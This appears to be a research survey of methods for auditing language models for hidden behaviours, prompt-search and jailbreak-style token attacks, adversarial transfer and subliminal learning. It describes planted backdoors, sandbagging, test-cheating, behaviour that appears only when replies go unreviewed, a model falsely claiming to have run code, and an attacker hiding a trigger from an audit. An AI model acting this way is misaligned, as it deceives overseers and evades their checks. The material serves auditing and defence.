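Three of the tools change how the agent samples from the target. Text completion gives the target raw text without chat formatting, prefilling fixes the first words of its reply, and user sampling makes it write the user's next message. In the assisted versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the agent gets all the outputs.

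| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The four remaining tools, including sparse autoencoders, read or change the model's activations. All four did worse than the top three.

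The winning margin depends on how the behaviours were planted. Assisted text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, but its overall rate implies only about 31% on models trained on conversations. This may be because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour writes more of them when given raw text. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

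User sampling can expose a trigger in a similar way. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the tool made the model write user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

### Why useful evidence did not always help

Some tools produced good evidence in separate tests but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and it arises partly because agents used the tools too little or badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, they never tried it. With prefilling, they often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway. The second model helps by producing varied inputs that the agent would not have tried.

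Tools also distracted the agent. Models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the target about a third as often as agents without a tool.

Even accurate evidence did not always lead to the right guess. One model wrote code that returned the answers a test expected instead of solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents still asked general questions about puzzles and code.

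GCG would probably have similar problems. It needs a target output, which the agent doesn't have at the start, and the unintended triggers it finds would add more false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues tested only one agent, and a stronger one might do better. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), which gave automated auditors of coding agents different resources, also concludes that an auditor's results can depend on the context it receives.

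*Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents an add-on that trains a model to describe its own learned behaviours, and reports better results with it on AuditBench than with any earlier tool.

### Matching a clean model to a suspect one

Two methods from late 2026 avoid searching for a prompt altogether. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean. The method has four steps:

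1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts and record its activations.
2. Train the clean model to produce the same activations on those prompts.
3. Run both models on a new pool of prompts and measure how much their activations still differ.
4. Rank the new prompts by that difference.

The ordinary prompts are unlikely to include a rare trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. One measure of the remaining difference is

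score(x) = Σ over layers of [1 − cos(a(x), b(x))]

where a(x) and b(x) are the two models' activation vectors at the last token of prompt x. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

The difference is also large for prompts that only resemble the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to quote Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts by cosine distance, with an average of 0.00168 and a standard deviation of 0.000382. A group about Harry Potter in general scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, or about 0.0040. Prompts expressing obsession with other fictional series scored 2.74 standard deviations above it. An auditor who read the highest-scoring groups would have a good idea of the trigger without having seen it.

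The table gives a ranking score for the top ten groups. The score is 1 when the most relevant groups come first and about 0.01 when the order is random.

| Model | Hidden behaviour | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Voldemort quotations | 0.74 |
| Sleeper agent | A fixed reply after a code word | 0.34 |
| Gemma 2 | Deliberately poor multiple-choice answers | 0.83 |
| OLMo 3 | Cheating on coding tests | 1.00 |
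| Qwen2.5 7B, as released | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek 7B, as released | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.00 |

OLMo's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Only one group in the pool was relevant, and this model's extra training was almost entirely on graded tasks, so its activations might differ there even without cheating. Haselhorst and colleagues also added a few groups close to the triggers to the pool by hand.

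They tested whether an attacker could hide the Harry Potter behaviour by penalizing differences from the clean model during training, and concluded that this also weakens the behaviour. But one altered model still responded to 48% of triggers, while the Harry Potter group fell from 1st place to 31st. An attacker who needs the trigger to work only sometimes might accept that rate, and an auditor reading the top ten groups would miss the Harry Potter group.

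The method returns a ranking of prompts, which a person has to interpret. It helps least when the trigger is a meaningless string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also compares models, but it needs the suspect model's own base model. One of its two methods exaggerates the differences between the two models' next-token predictions.

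### Training only a few of the weights

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train the suspect model itself. They expect that a model that already shows a behaviour in rare situations will more easily learn to show it everywhere than a model without that behaviour.

The auditor first collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, without any trigger. The auditor then trains the model on them but lets only a random share p of the adjustable weights change. Another language model scores the trained model's replies to new prompts. The result is

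R = score after training a share p / score after training all the adjustable weights

For example, if full training gives a score of 75 and training 5% of the weights gives 48, R is 0.64. The auditor repeats this with a control model or with unrelated behaviours. If p is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour, so the auditor has to try several values.

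Kane and colleagues planted a different behaviour in each of five copies of Qwen3-8B. Each copy showed its behaviour only when the developer's instructions said that nobody would review the replies. Ten standard prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from clean controls, but training 5% of the weights distinguished all five. When they compared behaviours instead of using controls, the weight-training method identified the planted behaviour in four of the five models, but failed on the one that left tasks unfinished.

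It also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, using examples related to the hidden behaviours but not identical to them. Kane and colleagues had selected these seven because they showed their behaviours clearly, so the success rate on the full set may be lower.

The most realistic test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run any. At a p of 5%, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. A large prompt search had found prompts that elicited the false claims but none that elicited the other two behaviours.

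Some behaviours may be easier to learn than others regardless of a model's hidden features, so comparing a model with other models gives better evidence than comparing behaviours within it. Kane and colleagues made both comparisons for Gemma 3 27B, which tends to sound distressed in long conversations. It needed a smaller share of its weights to learn distressed replies than two similar-sized models did. It also needed a smaller share to learn distressed replies than to learn to answer in Greek or to keep mentioning birds.

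This method reveals neither the trigger nor any behaviour that the auditor hasn't thought of. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often it gives false alarms or misses a behaviour, and they have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Training a model to write the prompts

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, also searched for prompts, but trained a language model to do it. They had Llama 3.1 8B continue a million web passages, then trained a second copy, the investigator, to guess each passage from its continuation. They then had the investigator write several prompts for each output and trained it further to favour those that made the output most likely.

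This training tended to settle on one trick, asking the target to repeat the output. Later rounds therefore rewarded prompts that earlier investigators would not have written:

reward = ln P(output | prompt) − λ ln Q(prompt | output)

P is the target's probability of giving the output, and Q is the earlier investigators' probability of writing the prompt. The table uses made-up probabilities and a λ of 0.5 for the output "over the lazy dog".

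| Prompt | P | Q | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat after me: over the lazy dog | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| The quick brown fox jumps | 0.5 | 0.001 | 2.76 |

The second prompt gets the higher reward even though it works less often.

The auditor can also describe the desired output instead of specifying its exact words. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues tried to make the target model support 3,600 false answers to questions about common misconceptions. They succeeded for 85% of these answers, with 25 prompts per answer. However, the target judged whether its own replies counted as successes. For the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, one prompt was a first-person horror story, and the target continued it, which is hardly a factual error.

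The investigator's reported success rate at producing prescribed harmful sentences is 98.8%, compared with 57.0% for GCG. But the GCG figure comes from an earlier study with a different model and test set, so the gap doesn't show how much better the investigator is.

*BLOOM-WILT* gives a fairer comparison. It extends Bloom, an Anthropic tool that writes test scenarios for a behaviour the researcher names. The table shows how strongly Qwen3.5-4B displayed one harmful behaviour over 100 scenarios. Every method except the first had the same amount of computation.

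| Method | Average behaviour score |
|---|---|
| One conversation per scenario | 23.5% |
| Best of several conversations | 51.0% |
| Token search for a suffix (BEAST) | 31.7% |
| Token search for a suffix (FLRT) | 33.5% |
| Auditor model revises its readable messages | 66.2% |
| Altered sampling of the target's replies | 99.5% |

Both token searches did worse than trying several conversations. Neither used gradients, though, so GCG, which does, might have done better. The last method favours words to which the model gives high probability both normally and when told to show the behaviour, instead of searching for prompts.

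### Readable prompts at a larger scale

Transluce, a research organization that worked on the investigators, later trained agents to write realistic prompts that elicit rare behaviours. According to its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, Transluce guides the search with a lower bound on how often and how strongly replies show the behaviour.

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues over 1,300 patterns of odd behaviour in six open models. The researchers found them either by evolving prompts towards a behaviour, using access to the model's internals, or by generating and testing prompts in bulk. Like ARCA's search, theirs exploited mistakes in the scoring. For example, an early judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm. People therefore checked the results over several rounds, and a language model revised the judge's criteria to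 match their labels.

One of the behaviours is a sudden change of language, which ARCA had also searched for. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. This is a much better example than "lieu latitude faire", because a student might well ask that question. Chowdhury and colleagues don't know why it happens. A reader can understand the prompt and still not see why the model answered in Russian, so readable prompts may also contain cues that people miss.

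They also sampled many replies to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Some behaviours appear in 1% of replies and others in nearly all of them. These rates apply only to the tested prompts and don't measure how often users write similar ones. Anthropic has tried to address this by searching for whole categories of user queries that often lead to bad replies.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Must the auditor name the behaviour? | Is the finding readable? | Does it reflect ordinary use? |
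|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token search (GCG, ARCA) | Weights | Up to hundreds of thousands of tests per prompt | Yes, as a score | Usually not | Rarely |
| Agent with assisted prompting | Control over the chat format | Many model calls per audit | No | Yes | Partly, since some tools bypass normal chat |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Activations and a clean model | One short training run per suspect | No | Yes, as a ranked list of prompts | Depends on the prompt pool |
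| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Weights | Several training runs per behaviour | Yes, with examples | Yes, but without the trigger | No, it shows only a tendency |
| Trained investigator | Output probabilities during training | Large at first, then a few prompts per target | Yes, as text or a description | Mostly | More than token search, but not measured |

Kane and colleagues' limited-parameter fine-tuning runs on Gemma took about one GPU-hour each. At that rate, testing one behaviour at seven values of p on the suspect model and one control would take about 14 GPU-hours. The total grows with each behaviour the auditor tests.

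Token search looks like a poor first choice for a general audit of a chatbot. An auditor would do better to start with varied, readable prompts and add activation matching if a clean model is available.

Token search is more useful when the target is hard to describe in words, such as a latent with a misleading label. It also suits audits of what an attacker could do, because attackers don't care whether a prompt looks natural. When the possible inputs or outputs are few enough, a program can check them all and show that something is absent, which none of the other methods can do.

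Prompt search is less certain to find arbitrary triggers. A language model is unlikely to guess a meaningless code word, and activation matching has no similar prompts to find. Scoring every token can find a short trigger such as "mb", but probably not a longer password that works only when complete.

Methods that generate fluent prompts don't search most of the text in which a non-human feature might appear on its own. An auditor looking for such features would still need to run a token search, then test whether the strings it finds affect the model when they appear in ordinary text.

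## Whether optimized prompts transfer as adversarial images do

Adversarial images often fool classifiers that weren't used to create them. This is a main reason to think they exploit patterns in the data rather than quirks of one network. Some optimized prompts also work on models that weren't used to optimize them. But the text experiments differ so much from the image experiments, and from one another, that similar success rates can have different causes.

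### Transfer between image classifiers

How often adversarial images transfer depends on the pair of classifiers and, as Crawford and colleagues found, on how strongly the attacker alters the image.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to shared non-robust features. Two classifiers trained on similar data are likely to learn similar features, so an alteration that changes those features should affect both. The researchers tested this with five network architectures and the harsher version of their relabelling experiment, in which images are altered to fool a classifier called ResNet-50 and all images of one class get the same wrong label. They trained each architecture on the relabelled images and measured its accuracy on ordinary photographs. They also trained each architecture in the normal way and counted how often ResNet-50's adversarial images fooled it. The architectures that were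 more accurate after training on the relabelled images were also fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial images.

The shared-feature explanation predicts this result, because both measures should depend on how easily an architecture learns the features that ResNet-50 uses. Nakkiran's non-transferring images also support it, since a new classifier trained on them learned nothing useful. But the result covers only five architectures, and one that resembles ResNet-50 in one way probably resembles it in others, which could also explain the result.

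The features that transfer may also be less strange than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, and uses this link to make adversarial images that push other classifiers towards a chosen wrong label.

Adversarial images transfer less easily when the attacker chooses which wrong label the classifier should give. An adversarial image usually counts as successful if the classifier gives any wrong label. That standard would be meaningless for a gibberish prompt, since almost any change to a prompt changes a model's output. Prompts have to produce a particular effect on the new model, so they are fairly compared only with images aimed at a particular label.

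### The text experiments side by side

The table lists the main transfer tests described so far. A "readable start" means that the search began with words related to the task.

| Experiment | Found on | Several models in the search? | Readable start? | Objective | Result on other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, inference | ESIM and Decomposable Attention | Yes | No | Change the label of entailments | Accuracy fell by about 90 points |
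| Wallace and colleagues, questions | BiDAF | Two copies of one model | No, apart from the false answer | Return a false answer | 7% to 50% of questions |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | No | No | Classify film reviews | 90.5% accuracy on RoBERTa large, whose own prompts scored 90.7% |
| Rakotonirina and colleagues | BERT base | No | No | Retrieve facts | 24.7% of facts, on 13 models |
| Rakotonirina and colleagues | BERT base and T5 large | Yes | No | Retrieve facts | 27.4% of facts, on the same 13 models |
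| Jones and colleagues | GPT-2 large | No | No | Produce an exact two-token comment | 4% of prompts |
| Melamed and colleagues, chatbots | Vicuna-7B | No | Yes | Match 100 replies | Top rating for 36% to 75% of prompts |
| Melamed and colleagues, Pythia | One size at a time | No | No | Match the original's continuations | Divergence 9% to 46% higher than for the new model's own prompts (four sizes) |
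| Duan and colleagues | Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B | Yes | Partly, from shuffled words | Let a model recover the original sentence | 80% of fact questions, against 54% with the shuffled words |

The rates in the last column are not comparable, because a prompt that transfers by a loose standard can fail by a strict one. Counting only the first token would raise the rate in Jones and colleagues' study from 4% to 50%. Classifying a film review only requires choosing between two words, so a prompt can transfer well just by identifying the text as a review.

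None of these models is current in late 2026. Duan and colleagues ran the newest test with harmless targets, and the most capable model they tested was GPT-4o. Results for harmless targets also don't carry over to attacks on safety training. Nicholas Meade and colleagues reported in 2024 that strings found against one safety-trained model often fail on others.

Some apparent transfer is between closely related models. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2024) describes prompts optimized to make a model's output very long, which also worked on models built from the same base model. The paper suggests that the prompts may contain meaning that language models share but people can't perceive. However, these models also started from the same weights, so the prompts could transfer even if they only exploit an accident of those weights.

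### Four explanations

Each of the explanations below predicts different limits to transfer.

| Explanation | Where prompts should transfer | What should weaken the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared predictive features | Between models trained on similar text, even without readable clues | Training data in which the pattern no longer predicts the output |
| Readable words | To any model that understands the words | Removing the words, along with any synonyms and translations |
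| Interference between features | Between models that arrange their features alike, even if the pattern predicts nothing in the data | A different arrangement of the features |
| Selection by the search | More widely when the search used several models | Searching on one model |

The word "nobody" is the best evidence for shared predictive features, because word counts in SNLI predicted its effect on three models trained on that dataset. But researchers have seldom been able to connect an optimized prompt for a general language model to a statistic of the model's training text.

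The five-architecture test also has no proper equivalent for text. The data from Duan and colleagues allow a crude version, because they used Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-70B in two experiments. After training on gibberish, Llama-3-70B did best relative to its readable-instruction counterpart, which it outperformed, followed by Llama-3-8B and then Gemma-2-9B. The models rank in the same order by the number of gibberish arithmetic problems they solved, but three models would match by chance one time in six, and the order changes if they are ranked on the gibberish questions about facts. With so few models, this is hardly evidence either way.

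Readable words in the prompts explain more of the results in the table, because other models understand these words as well as Vicuna does. They include "Absolutely" in the film-review prompts and the main words of the request in many of the twins.

If readable words fully explained transfer, more capable models should handle the gibberish at least as well as weaker ones. They often did in the question-answering tests, where Llama-3-70B did much better than Llama-3-8B. But GPT-4 got the lowest rating for 31 of the 100 twins, while Llama2-7B-chat got it for only 7. Perhaps GPT-4 more often replied that it didn't understand the message, a reasonable response that would still count as a failed transfer.

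The optimized strings outperform the shuffled words, which is a more serious problem for a simple keyword explanation. However, this advantage may come from better word order or hints for decoding, which a person could also use.

Selecting for transfer can help, as the two rows for Rakotonirina and colleagues show, though it didn't help with every pair of models. It can't explain the twins, because they came from searches on Vicuna only. A search with several models can only favour prompts that exploit something the models have in common. This affects how many prompts transfer, but they must still transfer because of shared features, readable words or interference.

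### Interference between features

When a network packs in more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, activating one feature slightly activates others. For features with directions v of length 1 and activations a, the signal that the network reads for feature j is

signal for j = aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The sum is the interference. It is usually small, because few features are active at once, but an attacker can make it large.

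*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) derives the best attack on a simple linear network. To move an input from class j to class k, the attacker changes the evidence for every class i in proportion to vᵢ · (vₖ − vⱼ). The best attack can therefore change the evidence for classes unrelated to j or k.

A made-up example with three classes in two dimensions shows why this matters for transfer. The attacker wants the model to classify a cat as a dog.

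| Class | Direction in model A | Effect on dog's lead over cat, A | Direction in model B | Effect on dog's lead over cat, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Dog | (0, 1) | +1 | (0, 1) | +1 |
| Truck | (0.6, −0.8) | −1.4 | (−0.8, 0.6) | +1.4 |

In model A, lowering the evidence for truck increases dog's lead. The best attack lowers the evidence for cat by 0.1, raises the evidence for dog by 0.1 and lowers the evidence for truck by 0.14. This increases dog's lead by 0.1 + 0.1 + (0.14 × 1.4) = 0.396. In model B, lowering the evidence for truck reduces dog's lead, so the same attack adds only 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.196 = 0.004. If model B's directions were a rotation of model A's, all the dot products would be the same and the attack would transfer in full.

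Stevinson and colleagues then trained small networks on three kinds of artificial data and tested attacks on 45 pairs of networks for each kind. The networks in a pair differed only in their random starting points. When the inputs were unrelated, each network arranged its features differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs occurred in pairs, 33% of attacks transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an earlier study of similar networks, found that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed.

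The evidence from realistic networks is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues found that image classifiers trained from different starting points develop similar interference patterns, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. This similarity makes transfer plausible but does not by itself show that an attack on one classifier would work on another. Gorton and Lewis counted the active sparse autoencoder latents in ResNet18, another image classifier. In its last stage, clean images activated 126 latents on average, compared with 128 for images from a one-step attack and 351 for images from a strong multi-step attack. Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in this network, so they could not measure how much of its vulnerability comes from interference.

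Interference and shared features are hard to tell apart in the image results because, in both accounts, similar training data makes attacks transfer. Only the shared-features account requires the altered pattern itself to predict the label in the data. Under interference, an attack may work through features of trucks even when the classes are cats and dogs.

Neither study tested text, but language models must have some interference. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B represents each position with 4,096 dimensions and chooses among more than 128,000 tokens, so the directions for those tokens have to overlap. One possible sign that prompt searches exploit this interference is the trigger for "when" questions, since word counts could not explain "bani" and "evergreen". The trigger's weak transfer would fit an imperfect match between the models' interference patterns, but it also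 contained a false date that the models sometimes chose anyway.

Researchers could test this explanation by counting the latents that an optimized prompt activates. If the prompt works by interference, it should weakly activate many latents unrelated to the output, and more of them than a random string of the same length does. The comparison is necessary because any strange text might activate many latents.

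### A preference hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, a model responds to a signal in which people can find no meaning. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of numbers. They filter out everything except numbers and train a "student", a copy of the original model, on 10,000 of these lists. The student often starts to name the cat as its favourite animal.

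The numbers are hard to distinguish from ordinary ones, even with simple statistical tests. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from a neutral teacher's. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student had the same starting weights, which their theory helps explain. Under certain conditions, a small training step on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. A student with different starting weights need not move the same way.

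Amir Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the signal travels through "entangled tokens". A model has too few dimensions to adjust the probability of every token separately, so making "owl" more likely also makes an unrelated number such as "087" more likely. Training on "087" might then make "owl" more likely. This is interference in the model's output layer, and it would occur only in models that happen to link the same two tokens.

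Entangled tokens are probably not the main cause, though. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment in which students still picked up the preference when trained only on tokens that were not entangled. Blank and colleagues propose that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in one direction, and that the student learns roughly the same shift. Adding the direction to a model made that model's own biased numbers easier to predict. Adding OLMo's direction to OLMo made numbers from a biased Qwen model harder to predict.

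Later work showed that common starting weights are not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students under different settings and counted those that preferred the animal more than every control student did. The last column gives the median rise in the animal's probability among only those students, so it overstates the typical effect.

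| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 points |
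| OLMo, different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The preference passed between different models in every condition, but far more weakly than within one model. In Pythia, sharing starting weights helped more than sharing the order of the data. In OLMo, sharing starting weights gave no clear advantage when the training text differed. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to come after long training that made the students worse at ordinary language.

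Even within one model, the effect is unreliable. Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced it in Qwen2.5-7B but found a weaker effect in Gemma and almost none in Ministral-8B. Nief and colleagues found that a Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of replies when it saw the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. They found no effect when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues did find one when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model.

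Evil twins got at least as many top ratings on two other models as on Vicuna, so they did not weaken in this way on every new model. The comparison with subliminal learning is loose, because subliminal learning changes a student's weights while a prompt changes only the model's input. But much of the difference is probably because the twins often contain words about the request, while the number lists contain no words about the animal.

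Another experiment by Tang and colleagues supports this reading. They gave the student the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, including animal names, while training it on text that mentioned no animals. The preference then passed between different models much more easily, in 26 of 30 pairs. When they used only the teacher's most likely tokens and removed the animal names, some of the preference still passed between copies of one model. Almost none passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million one, which suggests that transfer between these two models depended on the part of the signal that people could read.
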